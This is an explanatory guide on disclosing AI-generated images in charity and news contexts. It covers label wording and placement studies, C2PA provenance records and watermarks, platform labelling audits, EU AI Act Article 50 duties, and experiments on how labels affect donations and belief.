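Suppose a charity for seasonal farm workers publishes a realistic AI-generated picture of six men in a cramped dormitory. It based the picture on interviews with nine workers, who feared being fired if the charity photographed them.

A weak label would be "Image created with the help of AI", in small type at the end of the caption. "With the help of" could mean that somebody brightened a real photograph. Readers can't tell from this label whether the men exist, or whether six to a room is a fact or a guess.

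A strong label would have two parts. The charity could print this on the picture:

> AI-generated picture. These men are not real.

The caption would then begin:

> We made this picture with an image generator, using interviews with nine workers. They feared losing their jobs if we photographed them. Eight of them described rooms with six men. We invented the faces and furniture.

The words on the picture are short enough to read on a phone and stay there when somebody saves it. The caption explains what the charity generated, how and why, and gives readers some idea of how common such rooms are. The reason given has to be true. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research in which people responded better to synthetic news images when the publisher said it was protecting privacy than when it said it was saving money, so a charity may be tempted to claim privacy when the real reason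 was its budget.

The label should appear where people first see the picture, including in the preview image on social media. It should overlap something important in the scene, because anybody can crop out a label in the margin without spoiling the picture. A video needs the label at the start and again whenever the synthetic material appears, as in the BBC's captions, because people may share clips that leave out the opening. Screen readers, which blind people use, generally can't read words printed in an image, so the charity should repeat them in the text description.

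Hashtags are a poor substitute because disclosures in hashtags and descriptions are often hidden when users first see a post, according to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram. The charity should also switch on the platform's own label. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all offer one, though X doesn't require creators to use it and Instagram doesn't require it for still images.

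Adding detail to a label may not put people off. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw labels with three levels of detail. They found the more detailed labels clearer, more informative and more trustworthy, and were no less interested in engaging with the image. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people, varying the tone of the wording, the icon and colour, the position and the amount of detail. Labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but how far they trusted the label depended on its design. The labels didn't significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share the post. Both studies rely on what participants said they would do.

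### Stating AI origin or warning of harm

The farm workers' label states where the picture came from. Platforms can also use labels that warn of possible harm, such as "misleading" or "manipulated". *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing a synthetic image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

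Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people produced the largest drop, 0.34. But a label that mentioned only AI had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, though they were looking at a single post with a banner directly below the picture. People scrolling through a feed would probably miss it more often.

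Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found no advantage in labelling an image "Misleading" rather than "AI-generated". They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with synthetic or AI-altered images. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28. The comparison isn't clean, though, because smaller text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the image.

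Harm labels suit a platform or fact-checker dealing with someone else's deception. A charity that thinks its own picture could mislead should change it rather than publish it with a warning.

Origin labels can cause the opposite problem and make people doubt true claims. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge posts that paired true or false claims with synthetic or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with synthetic images, as intended. They also reduced belief in true claims illustrated that way, and made false claims with human-made images more believable. The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that used synthetic images to illustrate true claims, so they rewrote the captions of false ones, which may have left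 some odd combinations of picture and text.

A charity reporting a real eviction should therefore state separately that the event happened and that the picture is AI-generated, for example: "The eviction took place on 3 May, and we have seen the court order. This picture of it is AI-generated." None of these experiments tested whether such wording restores belief in the event.

### Google's objection and a trial of fuller credits

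In its case study for Partnership on AI, Google objected to labels that state only whether AI was used. Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* summarises the argument that such labels can make it harder to judge whether content is trustworthy. A photograph of a 2015 flood, reposted as last night's, would carry no AI label, while an accurate diagram made with AI would. Google wants people to be able to see a picture's source, its age and where else it has appeared. It still recommends a prominent label when deceptive content could do serious harm.

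Google also feared that people would assume unlabelled content was authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that exposure to labels did make unlabelled images seem more authentic, but only by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. The increase was significant for real photographs, where the extra trust was warranted, but not for unlabelled synthetic images, though the study was too small to compare the two reliably. Google has an interest in the matter because it owns YouTube and would have to apply many of these labels itself, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. The concern is a good reason to add context to labels, but not to drop them.

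LeeYouk's study tried to provide this context in a social media feed. Creators recorded which AI technique they had used. They could also add its purpose, the model, the prompt and any source pictures, and mark the parts of the image that AI had changed. Viewers could open these credits, see how consistently a creator had disclosed AI use, and blur the AI-made parts. If they shared a post, the system sent the blurred version by default, with the explanation on top. An automatic detector checked for undisclosed AI use.

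The study had 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States. Each creator uploaded three pictures about the conflict between the US and Iran, one wholly synthetic and two AI-enhanced. Each viewer judged nine posts: three with wholly synthetic images, three with partly synthetic images and three with original images. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. In 26 of the 135 judgements, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture. This is a good result, because honest disclosure shouldn't make a picture of an invented air strike more believable.

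The creators' credits were less reliable. For the wholly synthetic air strike, nine chose "scene simulation", but one chose "audio cleanup" for a silent picture. Six marked nearly the whole image as synthetic, three marked part of it and six marked nothing. In another task, which supplied no source picture, nine attached one anyway. A charity using such a system would need somebody to check the credits. The detector couldn't replace that person, because in a separate test on 400 images it detected 73% of wholly synthetic pictures but only 35% of partly edited ones, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of real ones.

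LeeYouk did not include a group that saw the same posts with a plain label, so the study can't show that fuller credits work better. A checklist also prompted the viewers to open the credits, which few people may do in an ordinary feed. The safest course for a small charity is to put the important facts in the label itself. The creators chose to display only the purpose over the altered part of the picture in 33 of 45 cases when asked which details to show there.

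### Signed records, watermarks and fingerprints

The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A record works in five steps:

1. A camera, image generator or editing program collects statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data. Changing even one bit of the data produces a different hash.
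3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key belonging to the signer, often the company that makes the tool.
4. It stores the signed package in the file. C2PA calls this package a manifest, or in plainer language a Content Credential.
5. Later, other software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If somebody has altered the picture without adding a new record, the check fails.

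An editing program that supports the standard can add another record when the user exports the picture, so the file builds up a history.

An image generator adds an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, by making changes across the image that are too faint for people to notice. A matching detector then looks for the pattern of changes. Each detector finds only the watermarks it was built for, and many companies don't offer a detector to the public. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported finding detectors for six of 13 companies and fooling all but one of those detectors.

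A fingerprint is a summary of an image's visible patterns. Software calculates it without changing the image and stores it in a database with the provenance record. When a copy turns up without its record, the software calculates a new fingerprint and looks for the closest match. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*, a technical explainer, describes exact hashes as "precise and fragile" and fingerprints as "tolerant and fuzzy". Shrinking a picture changes its hash completely but its fingerprint only slightly.

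| Mark | What a valid result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who signed the statements, and that nobody has changed the file since | Whether the statements are true |
| Invisible watermark | The image probably came from a tool that adds this watermark | Who made the image, and whether the accompanying claim is true |
| Fingerprint match | The image closely resembles one in the database | Whether the match is correct and the stored record is accurate |

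C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust in a signed record on the signer's identity, not on any check of the scene, so the record is only as reliable as its signer. If somebody points a signing camera at a synthetic picture on a screen, the record will correctly state that a camera took the photograph, but it won't show that the picture was synthetic.

A missing mark proves even less, because the generator may never have added one, a platform may have deleted it, or the detector may be built to find a different company's watermark. Many real photographs have no signed record either, because most cameras don't create them. If fact-checkers treated every unmarked picture as real, a forger could fool them by using a generator that adds no marks. Treating every unsigned photograph as suspect would lead them to reject most of the genuine evidence from a war.

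### How often platforms show labels and keep marks

Many platforms say they look for these marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published policies, found that nine platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mention using signals that a tool attaches to a file when generating it. Pinterest says it also uses software that can recognise synthetic images that have no obvious marks.

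Two audits in 2026 tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* and checked for labels 24 hours later. The table gives the share each platform labelled.

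| Platform | Indicator, March | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Together, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 September uploads, or 61%. Instagram's large apparent improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different tools and the second was small. Indicator saw progress on the other four platforms since its first audit in October 2025, which found repeated failures across 516 posts.

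Some of the failures had simple causes. In March, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, explains that those three platforms weren't reading the part of the file where Meta had recorded the use of AI. In September, TikTok failed to label either of the files made with OpenAI's tools, though both carried a C2PA record and TikTok says it reads such records.

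The September audit also covered posts by ordinary users. The researchers collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand, using the EU's definition of a deepfake. They found 43 deepfakes among posts collected with search words such as "flood" and "war", and only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

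Even when a platform applies a label, users may not see it. About 40% of the AI labels on Instagram posts and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their own uploads where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original provenance data had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their marks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new machine-readable record of its own label. A picture saved from another platform and reposted elsewhere would often lack the data that the next platform checks for.

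### How ordinary copying removes labels and marks

People can lose an image's mark without intending to deceive anyone. A screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the signed record. Resizing an image or saving it in another format can also remove the record, or leave one that no longer matches the image. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) explains that social media platforms make their own, often lower-quality versions of uploaded files, and that the files change further as they spread between platforms.

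Watermarks and fingerprints generally survive more changes to an image than signed records, but heavy cropping, compression or editing can still defeat them. A visible label survives a screenshot only if it is on the picture, and even then a designer cropping the picture square for a newsletter may accidentally cut it off.

The charity for farm workers could prepare for this by making square, wide and tall versions itself, each with the label on the picture. It should keep the original file with its signed record, and publish the picture on a permanent page that explains how it was made. A fact-checker who finds an unlabelled copy could then trace it to that page with a reverse image search. The charity should also download its posts from each platform to check whether the label is visible and the signed record is intact.

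### When provenance data endangers an activist

The information that makes a recording credible can also identify the person who made it. Suppose a woman films soldiers beating her neighbour, and her phone attaches a signed record of the time and place to the video. A court could use that record to check her account, but the soldiers could use it to work out which window she was standing at, even if it didn't include her name.

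C2PA lets people remove particular statements from a record, and the new record shows that something was removed. This protects only copies made afterwards, so she would have to remove the location before sending the video to anyone. Deleting the whole record from the file may not be enough if a database holds another copy, because someone could find that copy using a fingerprint or watermark designed to recover lost records. Before she starts filming, she needs to know what her app stores online.

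It would be safer for her to send the signed original over an encrypted connection to a human rights group she trusts. The group could check it and publish a copy without her data, signed in its own name. Viewers would have to trust the group, as readers trust a newspaper that quotes an anonymous source. Fact-checkers will still need other ways to verify footage, since anlen and Wojciak consider it impossible for everyone to adopt provenance standards.

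Film-makers who use face replacement run a similar risk. A C2PA record can include small preview images of earlier versions of a file, and one of those could show the interviewee's real face. Before release, somebody should check every preview in the finished film's record, as well as any names, dates and places.

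## Meeting the legal duties to mark and label

Some of this labelling has been compulsory in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. The article requires providers, who supply an AI system under their own name, to make sure that software can recognise the system's output as synthetic. Deployers, who use such a system for professional purposes, must tell the public when they have used it to make a deepfake. If a charity makes a picture with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the charity is the deployer.

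The charity can't rely on OpenAI's invisible marks for disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the notice without a special tool, no later than when they first encounter the image. A notice that viewers can easily miss, such as one under layers of menus, doesn't count. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

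### Who has to comply, and from when

A later amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended the deadline only for the marks that providers add. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The extra time has now run out, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

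Deployers, such as charities, never had this extension, and their duty to label deepfakes began in August. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, mentions the transitional period without limiting it to providers, so a charity could easily have concluded that it had until December.

Deepfakes generated before 2 August don't need labels, though the European Commission encourages publishers to add them where this doesn't take disproportionate effort. A charity that uses a synthetic picture from 2025 in a new appeal should label it anyway, because donors can't tell how old it is.

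The Act also applies to deployers outside Europe who foresee that people in the EU will see the result. The guidelines give the example of posting a deepfake on the open internet. An Australian law firm that generated something like *Exhibit A-i* today and put it on a public website would probably have to comply.

An organisation remains the deployer when others work under its control, so hiring a freelancer doesn't transfer the duty. It is not the deployer if it commissions an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding whether and how the agency uses AI. A charity that asks for an AI-generated image of a child, or supplies the prompt, has probably taken part in that decision.

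The guidelines exclude organisations that only distribute content made by others and had no authority over the AI system. A charity that buys a finished synthetic stock picture of a hungry child may therefore not have to label it under Article 50, while one that generates an identical picture must. Either picture would mislead donors without a label, so charities should label both.

National authorities can fine an offender up to €15 million or, if it is an undertaking, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The authorities must keep fines proportionate and consider factors such as the harm done and whether the breach was deliberate, so a small charity that forgot one label is unlikely to be fined anything near the maximum. Anyone who thinks a publisher has broken the rules can complain.

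### What counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would "falsely appear" to a person to be "authentic or truthful".

An image can be a deepfake even if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The European Commission wants publishers to consider the people they can reasonably expect to see the image, including children and others who may be easier to mislead, and not just the average viewer. Photorealism makes an image more likely to be a deepfake but isn't decisive.

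The word "existing" causes the most doubt. On a literal reading, a portrait of a wholly invented child resembles no existing person. The Commission reads the word much more widely, to include anyone or anything that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". It excludes, for example, dragons, people flying unaided and elephants driving cars. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that "plausibly existing subjects" were added to the earlier draft.

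The wide reading fits the purpose of the law, because a photorealistic image of a famine victim can deceive donors whether or not the victim exists. But it makes the word "existing" almost redundant, and a publisher facing a fine could reasonably argue that lawmakers would have written "realistic" if they had meant that. Even the narrow reading might not help the publisher much, because a picture of an invented child can still resemble a real place or event. If the appeal names a particular refugee camp, the picture may count as a deepfake of the camp.

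Three examples show how the definition works in practice.

*A replaced face in a documentary* is probably a deepfake. The interviewee and the volunteer who lent the face are both real people, and viewers expect a documentary to show what people looked like. The Commission lists inauthentic representations of people in documentaries among the changes likely to mislead. A caption like the BBC's "Faces have been digitally altered", shown whenever the interviewees are on screen, would probably meet the Act's requirement. Netflix's "digitally anonymized" is less likely to, because viewers couldn't tell from it that the faces were artificial.

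The Commission's reading of "deepfake" expressly covers realistic AI-generated people, so it includes a photorealistic image of an invented hungry child in an appeal. A charity that generates such an image should assume it needs a label.

*An openly painted scene* usually isn't a deepfake, because nobody takes it for a record of the event. The Commission gives an AI-generated cartoon version of an image of a historical event as an example of something outside the definition. But a painted style isn't always enough to keep a picture outside it. The guidelines treat a picture as inauthentic if it misrepresents how it was created, and they include artworks among the objects a deepfake can resemble. If a charity generated a crayon drawing and presented it as the work of a detained child, the drawing could well be a deepfake.

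Minor edits don't turn a photograph into a deepfake. Publishers can generally correct colours, adjust lighting or remove a passer-by without a label, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph may affect whether viewers see it as authentic. This distinction is close to the test of whether an edit changes what viewers would conclude.

AI-generated pictures of climate change may or may not count as deepfakes. In one of the Commission's examples, a television presenter walks through mountains while an AI-manipulated animation behind her shows how the glaciers have retreated. The animation isn't a deepfake, presumably because viewers understand it as an illustration. But a photorealistic image of a flood on a real street, posted without explanation, could easily be mistaken for news.

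### The lighter duty for artistic works

A publisher must still disclose a deepfake that forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a filmmaker could disclose deepfakes in the opening credits, and a gallery could in the exhibition leaflet.

Few campaign images will qualify for the lighter treatment. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and excludes any work whose nature might be unclear to its audience. If a work both informs and expresses something creatively, the ordinary duty applies. In an example close to human rights campaigning, the guidelines exclude a realistic AI-generated video of Holocaust scenes shared on social media.

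A photorealistic picture of police violence is informative when it accompanies a report on the subject, however carefully an artist composed it. So is a picture of a synthetic child in an appeal about hunger. But a satirical picture of a minister asleep on a pile of asylum claims would probably qualify, as long as the joke is obvious. The guidelines accept that some advertisements are evidently creative or fictional, so a charity's short drama, shown in a cinema and plainly a story, might qualify too.

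A project isn't evidently artistic just because its creator calls it artistic. Santiago Barros described IAbuelas that way, but he posted realistic faces and hoped that viewers would investigate their own origins. If he generated the portraits for European audiences today, it would be safer to put an ordinary label on each one. A picture might qualify as evidently artistic on a gallery wall but not in a news feed.

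### The Code of Practice and its icons

The Act doesn't specify what a label should look like. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) give detailed instructions in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 180 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments. Signing the code is voluntary, but non-signatories must still comply with Article 50. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

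The first part is for providers. Those who sign must normally mark each image in at least two ways, with signed data in the file and an invisible watermark. Together, the marks should survive ordinary changes such as cropping, compression and screenshots, as far as technically possible. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared tool or a signal in the image that identifies the right detector.

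The second part is for deployers, and its main instructions for images are simple:

- The label's main element is the letters "AI" in capitals.
- It appears on the picture, or seems to, where nothing else will cover it.
- People can notice it at once, without tapping or clicking.
- A video shows it at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals.

Labelling is more flexible for staff training. If only people inside an organisation will see a deepfake, the notice can be in the software or the room, provided they see the notice before the deepfake. That would suit a hospital that teaches with synthetic scans.

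Anyone may use the EU's three free icons, whether or not they have signed. One reads "AI generated", one reads "AI modified", and the third has only the letters "AI", so that publishers can add their own explanation. The law firm Philip Lee gives a replaced face in an authentic photograph as an example of "modified", so the "AI modified" icon would suit a photograph in which a witness's face has been replaced to disguise them. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has issued Slovenian versions, described in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*.

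In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". The full results were still unpublished when the code came out, so the size of the improvement was unclear. The code also acknowledges that a label is meant to tell people about a picture's artificial origin, not whether they can trust it. On the picture of farm workers in a dormitory, an "AI generated" icon could therefore replace the words "AI-generated picture", but the charity would still need the rest of its label and caption.

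A platform's label may not be enough. The European Commission allows deployers to rely on a platform's labelling tool if it produces a clear disclosure. But Instagram often puts its label only in the post's description, so a charity should also put the icon on the picture.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission's signatory list (2026). The first part had 103 signatories and the second 219, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part for providers. Midjourney, which produced the pictures for *Exhibit A-i*, IAbuelas and WHO's tobacco campaign, was not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to it if it offers its generator in the EU.

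The signatories to the second part are mostly companies, including many advertising and communications agencies, along with a few associations and foundations. Amnesty, Plan International and WWF have not signed. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, because regulators will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. A charity that publishes two synthetic pictures a year could follow the instructions without signing and keep a record that it did. Signing makes more sense for an organisation that uses deepfakes regularly.

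### Rules outside the European Union

Many other laws put the main duty on the companies that run AI tools and platforms. The table summarises four of them as they stood in early 2026. They may have changed since, so publishers should check the current text.

| Law and starting date | Who must act | What it covers | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms; users must declare synthetic content they post | Synthetic text, images, sound and video | Visible labels where content could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the file |
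| India's amended IT rules, 20 February 2026 | Services that let people make synthetic content, and large social media platforms | Realistic images, sound and video that people could take for real | A prominent label and permanent data in the file; large platforms must ask uploaders to declare it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | Businesses offering generative AI products or services | The output of those products, with a clearer notice for realistic images, sound and video | Advance notice to users and a label, which can be less obtrusive on artistic work |
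| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), 2 August 2026 | Companies whose generators have over a million monthly users | Images, sound and video | A hidden mark, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |

A charity that uses somebody else's generator usually isn't the party these laws regulate, but it may have to declare that a picture is AI-generated when posting it in China or on a large platform in India. It should also leave the hidden marks in place. An organisation with supporters in several countries could use the EU's visible label everywhere and add whatever declaration a particular platform requires.

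### Advertising, fundraising and likeness rules

A correctly labelled image can still break other laws. The European Commission points out that labelling a deepfake doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. For example, a charity that runs no hospital might generate a picture of a crowded children's ward, label it properly and imply that donations will pay for the ward. Donors would know the picture is synthetic but would still be misled about where their money will go.

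Fundraising rules can apply even where Article 50 doesn't. Britain's advertising code forbids materially misleading advertisements, including charities' appeals for donations. The Code of Fundraising Practice also forbids charities to mislead people through omission, inaccuracy or exaggeration. So a charity that buys a synthetic stock picture can't present it as a photograph of somebody it helps, even if Article 50 doesn't apply.

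Charities often hire agencies that follow the advertising industry's own guidance, which may be less strict than EU law. The Desk's *IAB updates AI disclosure guidance as regulators tighten rules* (2026) describes a framework from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade group. The framework calls for disclosure of pictures generated from prompts and digital versions of dead people, but generally not of a real person's synthetic voice if that person has authorised it. The European Commission, however, gives cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters as an example of a deepfake. An agency that cloned a campaigner's voice with her permission and published the recording without a notice could follow the industry's guidance and still break EU law.

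Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use synthetic performers, which are artificial figures that look human but don't depict any identifiable performer. The law covers advertisements with a commercial purpose, so it applies more clearly to a charity selling concert tickets than to one asking for donations.

If a deepfake shows an identifiable living person, the publisher also needs a lawful basis under EU data protection law and must inform that person about the use of their data. National laws on likeness may require permission. These duties apply to face replacement and to a portrait based on a real woman's photograph, even where the lighter rule for artistic works applies.

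EU data protection law doesn't protect the dead, so relatives have to rely on national law, which varies. In Germany, for example, publishing a portrait of someone who has died generally requires the relatives' consent for ten years after the death, with exceptions for matters such as contemporary history. A charity planning a film like "Listen to My Voice" therefore needs legal advice for each country where it will show the film, even if the family supports it.

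Some images are unlawful even with a label. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned using AI to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans using AI to make child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before a campaign against sexual violence generates a sexually explicit re-enactment in which viewers could recognise the survivor, it needs her explicit consent to that image, not just her general agreement to take part in the campaign.

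## Testing how audiences respond

A charity that labels a synthetic picture as the law requires may still raise less money with it than with a photograph or a drawing. Experiments are the best way to find out. Online comments, like those the University of East Anglia counted, come only from people who choose to write them, whereas researchers running an experiment randomly assign people to a version. If the groups are large enough, a difference in the average response probably comes from the version people saw.

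What the researchers measure also matters. Many of the experiments on synthetic images ask only what people would do, and a person can say they would give $20 without giving anything.

### Experiments on donations

*Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments with charity advertisements showing AI-generated faces of children. In the first, people who knew that a face was artificial were less willing to donate. They felt less empathy for the child, which was associated with expecting to feel less guilty if they gave nothing and seeing less emotion in the face.

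The second experiment compared reasons for using an AI-generated image, and charities did better when they stressed an ethical one. According to New Neuromarketing's *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, the most successful notice read "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy", but images with this notice still did less well than real photographs. In the third experiment, people accepted synthetic images in extraordinary circumstances such as disaster relief, where the images were likely to work about as well as real photographs. Donors may wonder why a charity didn't photograph a real child, and the reason is fairly obvious after a disaster.

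These were stated intentions, and people had seen far fewer synthetic images in 2023 than they have now, so the penalty found then is a poor guide to its size today.

*Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports three more experiments, all with Americans. In the first, 226 people saw an appeal with an AI-generated picture of somebody in need. Those who saw a notice about AI rated the appeal's credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for those who did not. In the second, 360 people saw an appeal for the wildlife charity WWF. The caption credited the picture to either AI or a professional wildlife photographer. The AI caption lowered credibility from 5.62 to 4.24 among people who thought of AI as machine-like, but only from 5.82 to 5.22 among those who thought of it as more human.

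In the third experiment, 180 people each decided how much of a possible $2 bonus to give to WWF, and the researchers later paid out 36 of the bonuses. People who read the AI caption chose to give $1.20 on average, about a quarter less than the $1.61 from those who read the photographer caption.

This result is weaker than it looks. An image generator made the picture both groups saw, so the photographer caption was false and a charity couldn't honestly use it. The gap between the groups combines any penalty for AI with any bonus for a professional photographer. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and some of the published figures can't be right. Gifts between $0 and $2 that average $1.61 can't have a standard deviation much above $0.79, but the paper gives $1.35.

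### Newer tests of clicks and gifts

In MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*, Russell James, who teaches charitable financial planning at Texas Tech University, summarises experiments by Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026). In one experiment, two versions of a Facebook appeal used the same picture, and the version that labelled it as AI-generated got about 25% fewer clicks. Clicks measure real behaviour, but they don't show whether people donated. Facebook's software normally chooses who sees each advertisement, so unless the researchers prevented this, some of the gap may come from differences between the two audiences.

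The other experiments help to explain the penalty, although they weren't about pictures. When a charity said that it used AI to write appeals or handle routine tasks, people thought it less sincere and more interested in financial targets than in helping. The effect disappeared when the charity said it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". In the last experiment, people could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag in aid of a children's charity. Disclosing the use of AI reduced payments when the charity offered the bag, but not when a company did.

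In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters. Letters that AI had written or edited raised donations about as much as letters by people, but the gain vanished once readers learned that AI was involved, even if it had only edited a person's letter. If the same is true of pictures, donors could penalise a charity that discloses using AI to tidy the background of a real photograph about as much as one that discloses generating the whole scene, but nobody seems to have tested this by measuring donations.

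By contrast, *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) found that AI-generated advertisements with concrete predictions about the future produced higher donation intentions than human-made ones. This may be because people expect software to be good at forecasting. That expectation would do little to help a charity whose picture shows a hungry child and contains no forecast.

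### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

The largest field evidence comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects such as games, films and gadgets. In August 2023, it began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared AI projects with other projects before and after the rule. Relative to the other projects, funds pledged to AI projects fell by 39.8% and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. If both figures describe the same typical project, the average pledge per backer also fell by about 21% (0.602 ÷ 0.761 ≈ 0.79).

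The researchers assumed that, without the rule, AI projects would have followed the same trend as the rest. That is a strong assumption for 2023, when public attitudes to AI were changing fast. The researchers also had to find the AI projects by searching for keywords. Kickstarter backers often expect to receive what they fund, so they have a reason to care about AI that donors don't. The rule covered every use of AI, from pictures to customer service.

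The fall was smaller when the disclosure was specific and sounded authentic, and larger when AI had done more of the work or when the tone was very enthusiastic. Experiments with invented pledges supported all these patterns. Too much enthusiasm made people suspect that the creator was exaggerating what AI could do, and then doubt the creator's competence. A charity would probably do better to write "We made this picture with an image generator because the families asked us not to photograph them" than "We are excited to tell their story through the power of AI."

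### News pictures and what readers believe

An AI-generated picture in a news article can have a much smaller effect on readers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The picture was either the original agency photograph or a close AI-generated copy, with or without a line underneath giving its source. Readers could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

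| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph with the photographer's credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI picture with a label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI picture nor the label significantly changed demand for the newsletter. However, the experiment could rule out only average effects above roughly 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Demand could have fallen by three points undetected, and a publisher would then lose about one subscriber in twelve.

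The last column is more worrying. More than four in ten readers thought a credited news photograph was AI-generated, and nearly half of those shown an AI label said the picture wasn't AI-generated. They had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing. But they had spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page and still hadn't taken in the one line that answered the question.

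Adena and colleagues also found that readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs, so suspicion of AI may not have caused the difference. People who distrust the media in general may both suspect AI and refuse newsletters. Others may have disliked the article first and then decided that the picture looked fake, especially as the question about AI came after the newsletter offer. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes the same problem in art. Without labels, people tend to credit the works they like to human artists, and it is unclear whether the liking or the belief comes first.

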